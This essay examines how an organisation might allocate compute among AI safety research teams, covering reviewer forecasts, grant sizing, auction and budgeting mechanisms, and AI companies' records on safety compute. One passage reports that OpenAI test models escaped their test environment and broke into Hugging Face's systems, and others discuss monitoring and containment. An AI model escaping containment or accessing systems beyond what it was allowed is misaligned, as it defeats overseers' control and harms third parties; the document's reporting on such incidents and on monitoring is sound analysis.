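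Other distortions can make reviewers' rankings look either less or more accurate than they are. NIH officials occasionally fund a poorly ranked application because they see something special in it. Those grants did better than their ranks suggested, which makes the ranks look less useful. But well-ranked grants also tend to receive larger budgets, which could have the opposite effect. Fang and colleagues add that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004. Newer grants tend to have better ranks because competition has increased, so rising citation rates could create a correlation between ranks and citations that has nothing to do with reviewers' judgement.

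A cleaner test would fund some proposals regardless of their scores. That would be expensive in medicine, but an organisation that uses a lottery can get some of this evidence at no extra cost if reviewers record their forecasts before the draw.

### A few large grants or many small ones

Even a funder that could identify the best researchers would still need to know how much money to give each of them. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. This is the study behind the comparison of one large grant with two small ones that Nintil disputed. They modelled a researcher's impact as

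$$I=aF^{\,b}$$

where F is funding. If b is below 1, returns diminish, and two half-size grants produce 2^(1−b) times as much as one full-size grant.

For the number of papers, b ranged from 0.39 in ecology to 0.84 in chemistry, so splitting a grant in two would produce 53% more papers in ecology and 12% more in chemistry. For citations, b ranged from 0.73 to 1.14, and none of the three estimates differed significantly from 1, the value at which splitting makes no difference. Two small grants yielded 20% more highly cited papers than one large grant.

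Fortin and Currie found no evidence that the funder could pick future high performers. Researchers whose grants grew did not become more productive on average, and the best predictor of a researcher's later impact was earlier impact. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences in impact between researchers.

Impact may also have been flat below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, which would suggest a minimum scale, but their sample had too few researchers to confirm this. That possible threshold matters more to safety teams than the average slope, because most of the grants were large enough to support some research.

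*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 publications on the subject. Most favoured spreading money more widely, and most of the empirical studies found flat or diminishing returns above a certain grant size, which varied by field and country. But only 24 of the 92 had data on grant size and performance, and 28 were opinion pieces or similar. Nearly half covered medicine. The usual arguments for concentration are that a project needs a critical mass of people and equipment, and that some large projects would otherwise be impossible. Diminishing returns above a threshold don't contradict either argument, since both are about funding below it.

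### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Many AI experiments are small enough that researchers can run every candidate and check forecasts of which would work best. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described pairs of competing ideas to 25 experts in language processing and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right for 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be from about 35% to 63%. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, much less than a manager would spend deciding how to allocate half a quarter's compute.

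Wen and colleagues' language model got 64.4% of the same pairs right and 77% of a larger set after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 earlier pairs. Without that training, leading models at the time did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar results with a much smaller model, which reached 77.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Both teams took most of their ideas from published papers, which leave out many failures, so these tests have their own selection problem.

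Newer models can predict some results without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could forecast the effect of 269 changes to small machine-learning programs on the programs' scores. Forecasts from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance (a correlation of 0.7) and got the direction right 82% of the time. Its accuracy varied widely between tasks, and all five models underestimated large changes in score.

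Correlation is a useful measure here because it determines how much a forecaster gains by choosing. If n experiments of the same size have values that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the one with the highest forecast is worth on average

$$\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,e_n$$

where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and true values, and eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. For five experiments, e₅ is about 1.16. Suppose they are worth 100 points on average with a standard deviation of 50, and there is compute for only one. A lottery yields 100 points, a perfect forecaster gets 158, and one with a correlation of 0.1 gets 106.

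*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better choices improve research over a full day. At each step, an AI agent wrote up to 15 candidate programs and had time to run one. Its average score was 0.684 when the program was chosen at random and 0.711 when a language model chose it. The score rose to 0.729 when the language model could also run pilots within the same 24 hours. Running every candidate and keeping the best, without counting the extra compute, gave 0.748. The language model's judgement alone therefore achieved about 42% of the possible gain over random choice, and its judgement with pilots about 70%.

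In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts at choosing a series of experiments. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best expert on each task to reach the same score. However, the tasks have clear scores, which safety research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, its compute efficiency fell by about half, but with only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

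### Judging safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Before any discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68% only on the 65 of 353 comparisons where the scorer reported strong confidence. Across all 353, agreement was 49%, so Baig and colleagues found no general benefit from discussion. Discussion did help confident reviewers correct simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal. A manager could use the same procedure to find the few comparisons on which reviewers have a clear view, and treat the rest as ties.

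Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that they are right, however, because they could all agree on the wrong proposal. Nobody ran the proposed experiments to check. Low agreement is more informative, because if two reviewers usually disagree, at least one is often wrong.

Some narrower safety questions are easier to forecast. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether fine-tuning a model on a given dataset will cause a particular kind of misbehaviour. Its accuracy is well above chance, and it doesn't need to run the target model. Such predictions could help a manager assess a fine-tuning experiment, but the manager would still have to judge how important the finding would be.

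### Several attempts and shared mistakes

An organisation that can't identify the best project can make several attempts. If k attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If five attempts each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Fortin and Currie use this reasoning to argue for many small grants, since each researcher is another chance at an important discovery.

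The calculation changes if the teams share an assumption that may be wrong. Suppose every attempt relies on the same measure of deception, which has a 50% chance of being valid. Each attempt succeeds 40% of the time if the measure is valid and always fails if it isn't. Each attempt still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts there are.

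| Attempts | Independent | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

After five attempts with the shared assumption, a sixth of the same kind would raise the chance of at least one success by only 1.6 percentage points. An attempt that measured deception differently would add more, even with a 3% chance of success. This is a good reason to fund an unpopular approach that reviewers consider unlikely to work.

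Safety teams that ask similar AI models for ideas could end up with fewer independent attempts than they think. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI agents read seven recent papers and proposed five follow-up experiments for each. For one paper, all eight of the agents and agent teams built on the four larger models listed the same experiment first.

Kanke also had nearly every experiment run, including the ones the agents ranked last. The agents' top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of the five in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, although AI models judged the value. Picking the top-ranked experiment was not clearly better than picking the one the agent had written down first.

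Correlation between projects matters only for some goals. Five attempts with a 20% chance each produce one success on average whether or not they share an assumption, so an organisation that wants as many useful results as possible can ignore correlation unless the results overlap. An organisation that needs a single working safeguard has to consider it, because attempts that share an assumption are more likely to all fail.

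The two goals can also favour different divisions of the same budget. Suppose 100 units of compute can fund either two experiments at 50 units each or five at 20 units each. Each larger experiment has a 60% chance of success, each smaller one has a 25% chance, and all the outcomes are independent.

| Division of 100 units | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Two experiments of 50 units | 1.20 | 84% |
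| Five experiments of 20 units | 1.25 | 76% |

The five smaller experiments produce slightly more successes on average, but the two larger ones are more likely to produce at least one success. Running more experiments helps only if making them smaller doesn't reduce each one's chance of success too much.

### How accurate the forecasts must be

In the five-team example, choosing between the group of B and C and the group of A, D and E by a fair coin toss is worth 100.5 points on average. Suppose each experiment's true value follows a bell curve around its listed value, with a standard deviation of half that value. If the true values are independent, the total for B and C exceeds the total for A, D and E by 7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 51.

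Now suppose the manager gets a forecast for each experiment and funds the group with the higher total. The forecasts have the same averages and spread as the true values, and a correlation of ρ with them. The expected result is

$$97+7\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{7}{51}\right)+51\,\rho\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{7}{51}\right)\approx 100.9+20.1\,\rho$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the same function as in the formula for statistical power.

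| Correlation of forecasts with true values | Average value (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100.9 |
| 0.1 | 102.9 |
| 0.3 | 106.9 |
| 0.5 | 111.0 |
| 0.7 | 115.0 |
| 1 | 121.0 |

Any positive correlation beats the coin toss. But a manager who ignored the forecasts and always funded B and C would average 104, so following the forecasts is worthwhile only if the correlation is above about 0.15. The correlation of 0.09 among top-ranked NIH grants would be too low. A manager who gave weak forecasts little weight could still gain from them, but at a correlation of 0.1 the average would rise only to 104.2.

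Accurate forecasts help less if the experiments are already predictable. With a standard deviation of 10% of each listed value, choosing projects using perfect forecasts would yield an average of only 105.5 points.

Bias does more harm than random error. Suppose the forecasts overrate A by 50 points because its leader is well known. The manager would then choose A, D and E about 80% of the time, and the correlation would have to be about 0.15 just to match the coin toss. Averaging reviewers' scores will not correct this if they all admire the same leader.

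## Whether teams report honestly and accept the result

Any forecast of an experiment's value relies partly on information from the team that wants to run it. Only A knows for sure whether its experiment needs 60 units, and A probably has the best idea of what the result would be worth, but it also has an interest in the answer.

### What each rule rewards

When the manager funds the most valuable set of experiments, a losing team can win by exaggerating the value of its experiment. B and C beat A, D and E by only 7 points, so any of the three losers can reverse the result by adding 8 points to its claim. E, for example, could claim 15 points instead of 7. The true total would then fall from 104 to 97, and B and C would have reason to exaggerate the next quarter. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* similarly warns against letting the users of a shared computer set their own priority, since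 they would always ask for the highest.

Teams can misstate the size of an experiment in either direction. A team that runs out of compute gets no result, so it is tempted to ask for extra. With a budget of 120 units, the best set would be A, B and E, worth 127 points. If A asked for 70 units instead of 60, the manager would fund only A and B, and the organisation would lose E's 7 points while A held ten units it didn't need. Padding a request is riskier for the team when the budget is tight. With 100 units, B would lose its funding if it asked for 55, because it would no longer fit alongside C.

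Asking for too little can do more damage. If A claims to need only 50 units, the manager funds A and B for an apparent total of 120 points. Near the end of the quarter, A asks for ten more units. The manager can take them from B, which leaves only A's 66 points, or refuse, which leaves only B's 54.

Some managers respond to inflated requests by cutting all of them. Wessen and Porter (2013), in *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad*, describe this at NASA, where teams expect cuts and so ask for more than they need. Under proportional division, B gets 25 units if it claims 50, and would have to claim 150 to get the 50 it needs. If every team tripled its claim, the shares would not change, but the manager would no longer know what any team needed.

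An equal split gives teams no reason to lie about value or size, but it rewards a group for registering as several teams. If A registered as six of ten teams, it would get the 60 units it needs. The other four teams would get ten units each, which is enough for E. The total would rise from 7 points to 73 until the others did the same as A.

Under staged funding, a team that doubts its own idea loses nothing by asking for a pilot. The manager could charge a penalty for failing. If an unsound idea passes with probability f, and a full-size run is worth G to the team, a penalty P keeps the team away when

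$$P\,(1-f)\ge f\,G$$

The penalty has to be a quarter of G if one unsound idea in five passes, and as large as G if half of them pass. Honest teams would also incur it whenever a promising idea failed, so a large penalty would discourage risky research.

Teams in a queue can shorten their jobs to get ahead of others. This happened with Mirage, an Intel Research system in which research projects bid virtual credits for time on 148 shared wireless sensors. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) identifies four bidding strategies from Mirage's first four months, including this one. Mirage sold time up to 72 hours ahead, and before a conference deadline users had booked all of it. New hours then went on sale one at a time, so a 16-hour request could win before 32 hours were available, however much the longer request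 had bid. Users kept shortening their requests until the winning ones lasted only two hours. An experiment that needed a longer run might never get one.

The operators fixed this, but within days a user found another weakness. The software ranked bids by credits per sensor-hour and filled the highest first. One project bid 1,590 credits for 97 sensors for 32 hours, or about 0.51 per sensor-hour. It lost to a rival that bid 130 credits for 40 sensors for four hours, or about 0.81 per sensor-hour. Everyone else wanted all 97 sensors, so the rival had no competition for the remaining 57 and bought them with two more bids, of 5 credits and 1 credit. Ng and colleagues planned to replace the ranking with a program that searches for the most valuable combination of bids.

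### Why firms ration money and audit requests

Company divisions ask head office for money much as teams ask for compute. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985) tries to explain why firms reject some projects that would pay for themselves and give others more than they need. It shows that rationing and this excess, or "slack", can both be part of the best policy when divisions know more than head office.

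For example, suppose an experiment is worth 60 points and needs 30, 40 or 50 units of compute, with equal probability, and only the team knows which. Each unit would earn 1 point elsewhere, and the team would use any spare units on work of no value to the organisation. If the manager approves any request up to a limit, the team will ask for the full limit whenever that is enough to run the experiment.

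| Limit (units) | Chance the experiment runs | Gain if it runs, after the cost of compute | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1/3 | 30 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 2/3 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 10.0 |

The best limit is 40 units. If the experiment needs only 30, the team has ten units of slack. If it needs 50, the manager turns it down, although it would produce 60 points and the same compute would produce only 50 elsewhere. In effect, the experiment must produce at least 1.5 points per unit, compared with 1 elsewhere. Antle and Eppen find the same pattern in firms, which set a minimum rate of return above their cost of capital.

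A manager who knew the true requirement would gain 20 points on average. Audits can recover most of the difference. If checking a request takes two units, the manager can approve requests of up to 30 units without an audit and audit anything larger, for an average gain of 18.7 points. This is better than the 40-unit limit as long as an audit takes less than ten units.

In *The Capital Budgeting Process*, Harris and Raviv (1996) studied a similar arrangement, in which a division gets an initial budget and can ask for more if it accepts the risk of an audit. They found that firms can still spend too little when capital is most productive and too much when it is least productive.

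*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) extended this to a manager who proposes one project after another and likes spending for its own sake. Under certain conditions, the best system gives the manager an account that head office refills over time. The manager pays for small projects from the account without approval. Head office audits projects above a set size and, if they pass, pays for them in full, even when the account could cover the cost. Spending from the account leaves less for later, which discourages waste on small projects, and the audits discourage waste on large ones.

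For the five teams, this would mean a few units each for small runs and a central budget for audited experiments. In Malenko's basic model, head office also never sees what a project was really worth, which is close to a safety research funder's position. But the model assumes that the first dollar spent on any project is extremely productive, which excludes experiments with a minimum scale, and that an audit reveals the truth. An outsider can check a team's memory requirements or repeat a few runs to measure noise, but the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study could barely agree on which proposals were better.

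### Charging teams for what they displace

Instead of auditing claims, the manager can charge for compute in a way that makes exaggeration unprofitable. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, each team states what its experiment is worth in credits, an internal currency. The manager funds the most valuable set, and each winner pays the loss it causes the other teams. If S* is the chosen set, winner i pays

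$$p_i=\max_{S:\,i\notin S}\sum_{j\in S}v_j\;-\sum_{j\in S^*,\,j\ne i}v_j$$

where S can be any set of experiments that fits in the budget.

Suppose a credit is worth one point to every team. Without B, the best set would be A, D and E, worth 97 points. With B in the set, the other teams get only C's 50 points, so B pays 97 − 50 = 47 credits. Similarly, C pays 97 − 54 = 43 credits. Each is 7 points better off than if it had stayed out.

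B's claim does not affect its price. B wins if it claims more than 47, and it pays 47 whether it claims 54 or 500. If its experiment were worth only 45, exaggerating could win it a run worth less than the 47 credits it paid. A could win by claiming 74, but it would pay 104 − 31 = 73 credits for an experiment worth 66. In general, if the other teams' claims are true, a team's gain equals the true value of the chosen set minus an amount it can't influence, so the team does best when the manager chooses the set that is really the most valuable.

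VCG also discourages teams from understating an experiment's size. If A claimed to need 50 units, it would win alongside B, pay 50 credits and then fail to finish. This deterrent only works if the manager refuses to give A ten more units later.

### What the payments need to work

The credits have to be worth something outside the auction. If B has no other use for them, it loses nothing by paying 47, and might as well claim 1,000. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008) drew this lesson from running Mirage and a second system, Bellagio. In *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, they argue that users must benefit from saving credits. If credits are too easy to get, everyone bids as much as possible and users have to fall back on social conventions to decide who goes first.

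Both systems taxed savings above a baseline so idle users could not build up huge balances. A similar tax would hurt teams saving for a large experiment. If every team received 20 credits a quarter and a unit always cost one credit, team A could buy its 60 units in the third quarter. With a 25% tax on credits carried over, it would have to wait until the fifth.

Mirage and Bellagio also shared the winners' payments among all users. Neither used VCG, and sharing VCG payments this way would give teams a new reason to lie. If the organisation split the 90 credits collected from B and C equally among the five teams, each would get 18. But B could lower its claim from 54 to 48 and still win at a price of 47. C's price would then rise from 43 to 49, which would raise B's refund to 19.2. The organisation should therefore cancel the credits it collects and issue new ones by a formula that ignores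 the bids.

A team also needs enough credits. If B has only 40, it can't buy a run worth 54 to it. Reporting honestly is a team's best strategy in a single VCG auction, but AuYoung and colleagues note that this does not automatically hold in repeated ones. What a credit is worth next quarter depends on who else will be bidding then, so each team again has to guess about its rivals.

VCG does not prevent collusion either, and five teams in regular contact could easily arrange it. If B and C both agree to claim at least 66, each pays only 31, the combined value of D and E. The organisation still funds the right experiments but collects 62 credits instead of 90. The losing teams can do more harm. If A claims 100, D claims 30 and E claims 20, they win. A pays 54 credits, D and E pay nothing, and the organisation gets 97 points instead of 104.

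### Pooling equal shares

Teams might not need an auction if they could make deals. Suppose each team owns its equal share of 20 units, and any group can pool its shares, run the best experiments that fit, and divide the value among its members using credits. All five teams can produce 104 points by running B and C. The difficulty is dividing those points so that no team or group of teams wants to leave the deal.

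| Group that could leave | Pooled units | Best use | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 | A | 66 |
| A, D and E | 60 | A | 66 |
| B, C, D and E | 80 | B and D | 78 |

Each group will leave unless its members receive at least as much in total as they could make on their own. The three groups' demands add up to 210 points. Every team belongs to exactly two of the groups, so the sum counts each team twice. The five teams would therefore need at least 105 points to satisfy all three groups, but they have 104.

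No division satisfies all three groups, because their demands conflict over A's share. The first two groups both include A and between them include each of the other teams once, so their shares add up to the full 104 points plus A's share again. Together they demand 132, so A must get at least 28. But the group without A demands 78, which leaves A at most 26.

Economists call the set of divisions that no group would want to leave the core. Here the core is empty. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem, from the 1960s, says exactly when this happens. Imagine that each team can divide its time among several groups, and that a group operating for a fraction of the time produces that fraction of its value. The core is empty if and only if some such timetable produces more than everyone working together. In symbols, a stable division exists exactly when

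$$\sum_S \lambda_S\,v(S)\le v(N)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \lambda_S\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{S\ni i}\lambda_S=1\ \text{ for every team } i$$

where v(S) is what group S can produce, λ_S is the fraction of time it operates, and N is the set of all five teams. If each of the three groups in the table operates half the time, they produce 105 points, one more than v(N).

Suppose the teams agree to give A 26 points, B and C 38 between them, and D and E 40 between them. A, B and C would then get 64 points in total but could make 66 by leaving. If they left, D and E could pool their 40 units and run both their experiments, so the organisation's total would be 97 points. If A, D and E left instead, B and C would have only 40 units, too few for either experiment, and the total would be 66.

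If any group that broke away lost 1.6 points, that small barrier would be enough for the teams to settle on 24.8 points for A and 19.8 for each of the others. The manager could create it by penalizing withdrawal or by making agreements binding for the quarter. The teams could also lend each other compute and return it later, using credits like Karma's, but a team that had already had its turn might refuse to return what it borrowed. If the manager never gives teams ownership of their 20 units, they can't withdraw them, though they can still complain.

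### Credit systems in practice

In 1968, Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on Harvard's PDP-1 computer, the earliest such system AuYoung and colleagues know of. The price rose and fell with demand, and administrators could give more important projects better access. The auction also avoided the swings in use that often came with monthly budgets. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, observe that researchers have revived the idea every few years since, but it has not caught on. AuYoung and colleagues suggest that many users are uncomfortable putting a price on their own work and may prefer a simple queue.

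NASA had more success with the instruments on its Cassini mission to Saturn. A spacecraft project usually keeps a reserve of mass, power and money. Robin Hanson, who managed the Cassini market as a graduate student, wrote in a mailing-list message (Hanson, 1999, *Re: JPL: Cassini Mission Status*) that managers hand out this reserve at the last minute to whichever teams look most desperate, so teams have little reason to be careful. According to Matson (2011), in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation*, teams also hide anything they haven't used, in case the manager takes it back.

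Cassini's managers instead gave the teams the whole reserve at the start, about 15% of the payload's resources, and let them trade mass, power, data rate and each year's budget. Teams could also lend money they did not need until later. A broker and a computer program arranged swaps among three or four teams. Senior managers could veto a trade, but nobody could appeal a trade once it was made. The project also promised to fly every instrument that arrived on time and within its limits.

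Wessen and Porter report that costs stayed within 1% of the original estimates and that the mass of Cassini's payload fell by 7%. By comparison, *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance* found that instruments on 26 NASA science missions cost on average 74% more than their initial allocation. All 18 of Cassini's instruments, including those on its Huygens probe, flew to Saturn. The trading may not fully explain these results, since the promise of a flight also gave teams a strong reason to stay within their limits.

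Trading also suited Cassini's resources, because one team had spare kilograms, another had spare watts, and even a small amount of either was useful. Safety teams all want compute, and they need it in large blocks. The closest equivalent for them is Cassini's lending between years. A safety team could give up compute it can't use this quarter in return for more later.

Google tried an internal market for ordinary computing in the late 2000s. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes six trial auctions in which engineering teams used budget dollars to trade processors, memory and disk space with each other and with the company. Prices rose in busy clusters, and some teams sold their space there and moved to emptier clusters. Others paid a large premium to stay, and Google learned from this how expensive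 it would have been to move them.

Google rejected VCG because it is hard to compute for so many bidders and charges winners different prices for the same resource. Under VCG, for example, B would pay 0.94 credits per unit and C would pay 0.86. Google instead used a clock auction, which raises the price of any resource in short supply until demand no longer exceeds supply. Each bidder gets everything it asked for or nothing, so the auction never funds part of an experiment.

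A clock auction would still work badly for the five teams. As the price per unit rises, E drops out above 0.70, D above 0.80 and C above 1.00. A and B still want 110 units between them, so the price keeps rising until B drops out above 1.08. Only A runs, for 66 points, and 40 units go unsold. No single price would select only B and C, because A would also buy at any price C could accept. This problem probably mattered less at Google, which had about 100 bidders.

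Google's teams got better at using the market. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between winning bids and final prices fell from 0.92% to 0.09%. Some teams also learned to profit from price differences between auctions. Stokely and colleagues say this led Google to redesign its budgeting process to discourage teams from hoarding resources and overestimating their needs.

Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, later gave researchers credits to buy chips at a price that changed with demand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, some researchers pooled their credits and used those of colleagues who were asleep or on vacation. Anna Goldie, a former researcher there, called this a powerful way to make something happen.

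Pooling was much harder for the largest experiments. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who had helped lead Google Brain after running engineering at OpenAI, recalled that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs. Even if 20 colleagues each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only 36% of the time. Luan believes Google would have beaten OpenAI to large language models if it had given half its chips to Noam Shazeer, a researcher who already wanted to build a trillion-parameter model. But he has the benefit of hindsight, and a manager at the time would have had to pick Shazeer out from everyone else with a large idea.

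In 2023, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. Andrew Dai, another former Google researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that people who want more compute now often choose short-term questions that could improve the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because leaders find those easier to support. Researchers no longer need to persuade 20 colleagues, but they have a new reason to describe their work as what leaders already want.

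## Whether promised compute arrives: the record inside AI companies

Every plan for the five teams relies on the 100 units staying available for the whole quarter. B and C produce 104 points if each runs on half the cluster for 90 days. If the company takes the chips back for good on day 45, each team has used 25 units and neither has a result. If B had used the whole cluster first, it would have finished that day and the organisation would have 54 points. Teams at OpenAI and Google have had compute refused and interrupted, so the order of the experiments can matter as much as which ones are chosen.

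### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that the team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research at a human level, then scale it up with vast amounts of compute. OpenAI publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

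Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. About six sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra "flex" compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

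The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader and a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The sources said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. A team that relies on one person's influence can lose its compute when that person loses standing, even if no one formally withdraws the promise.

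### What 20% over four years could mean

One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year.

These grants are very different for a team whose experiments need a minimum scale. Suppose the compute a company has secured when it makes the pledge supplies 400 units a year, as in the five-team example. The safety team can use each year's share at any time that year but can't carry it over, and every experiment has to finish within the year.

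| Meaning of the pledge | Units in each year | Total units | 50-unit experiments | Or 10-unit experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 320 | 4 | 32 |
| 5% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 8, 8, 8, 56 | 80 | 1 | 5 |

The last two plans provide the same total compute. With 5% a year, the team can run eight experiments the size of E's but never one the size of B's. If most of the compute comes in year four, it can run B's experiment once, after three years in which it can't even run E's. The company may also abandon the pledge before then, and the Superalignment team lasted about ten months. If there is a 30% chance at the end of each year that the company abandons the pledge, the fourth year's share has only a 34% chance of arriving.

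If the team can save its progress and resume the next year, the even plan is better for the large experiment too. At 5% a year, B finishes halfway through year three, nearly a year earlier than under the delayed plan.

Even under the most generous version, quarterly budgeting can leave B with no more than an equal share. If B's experiment has to finish within one quarter, 20% of the company's compute gives it only 20 units to use.

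The words "to date" also limit the pledge, because they fix the amount while the company keeps growing. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of its starting compute is 2.5% of its total three years later. That doesn't matter to a team whose experiments stay the same size, but a team that studies each new generation of models could end up with too little compute.

### Grants too small to use

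OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that those who did not work on large language models often had their requests refused or received too few credits to validate their research. The article, republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, draws on interviews with ten current and former employees. It doesn't identify these researchers as safety teams, but any team whose experiments need a minimum scale could have the same problem.

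Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting long-term work. He said foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" under way. That could be true even if many projects received too little compute. For example, if 300 projects equally shared 600 of a company's 1,000 units of compute, each would get two.

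### Who decides

The Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes Chen ranking about 300 internal projects and helping to decide which ideas get compute. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the Superalignment team that its requests for more compute had been refused. Kahn's sources said that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

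Scientific disagreements can also decide who gets compute. The Irish Times reported that Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after leaders rejected his appeals for more computing power and staff. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the company's existing architecture was more promising.

OpenAI's safety teams are also asking for compute when the company doesn't have enough for its main products. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says the company's top priorities are a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that it won't have enough compute even for those two.

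Google told the Los Angeles Times that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing customers' current needs against long-term research. But co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until recently, has expressed frustration about how little compute goes to long-term research.

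A strong reputation doesn't guarantee a stable allocation either. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who David Luan thought should have received half of the company's chips. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

### When a large training run takes the chips

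In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because of a large training run, former researcher Andrew Dai told the Los Angeles Times. Some people abandoned their work as a result. Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai said supply is tight whenever the company is training large models.

A similar pause would be especially hard on teams that had agreed to wait. In the two-quarter plan, B and C run first while A, D and E each lend them 20 units. If the company takes the whole cluster in the second quarter, the three lenders get nothing in return that quarter. They lose only time if they can run in the third quarter, but if they give up, the organisation loses 97 of the plan's 201 points.

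The manager can reduce this risk by running the three one at a time on the whole cluster, smallest first. E and D would both finish by day 36, so a cut on day 45 would affect only A.

### More compute for safety in 2026

OpenAI changed its priorities after two events in 2026. In July, models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety.

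In September, Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The total share that goes to safety could be higher, because this figure covers only the compute that was moved. It also combines monitoring with other safety work, which has very different needs.

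Monitoring checks what models do while they train and run, mostly with other AI systems, whereas safety research produces knowledge for later use. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute (used to run models and produce output) that it covers. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this doesn't mean OpenAI devotes 20% of its GPUs, budget or researchers to alignment.

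The company did not tell reporters what share of its total compute it monitors. If monitored inference used a quarter of all its compute, monitoring would use another 5%, rising to 10% if monitored inference used half. Monitoring alone could therefore account for the entire shift that Chen described, with no extra compute for safety experiments.

In a shortage, a company also has more reason to give chips to monitoring than to safety experiments. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and a training run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time. A company that wants to keep training therefore has to keep monitoring, but it can postpone a safety experiment without stopping the run. Monitoring may be the better use of compute after a break-in, but a company that counts monitoring and safety research in one "safety" budget could increase that budget while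 its research teams receive less.

### Where compute goes when a company restricts a model

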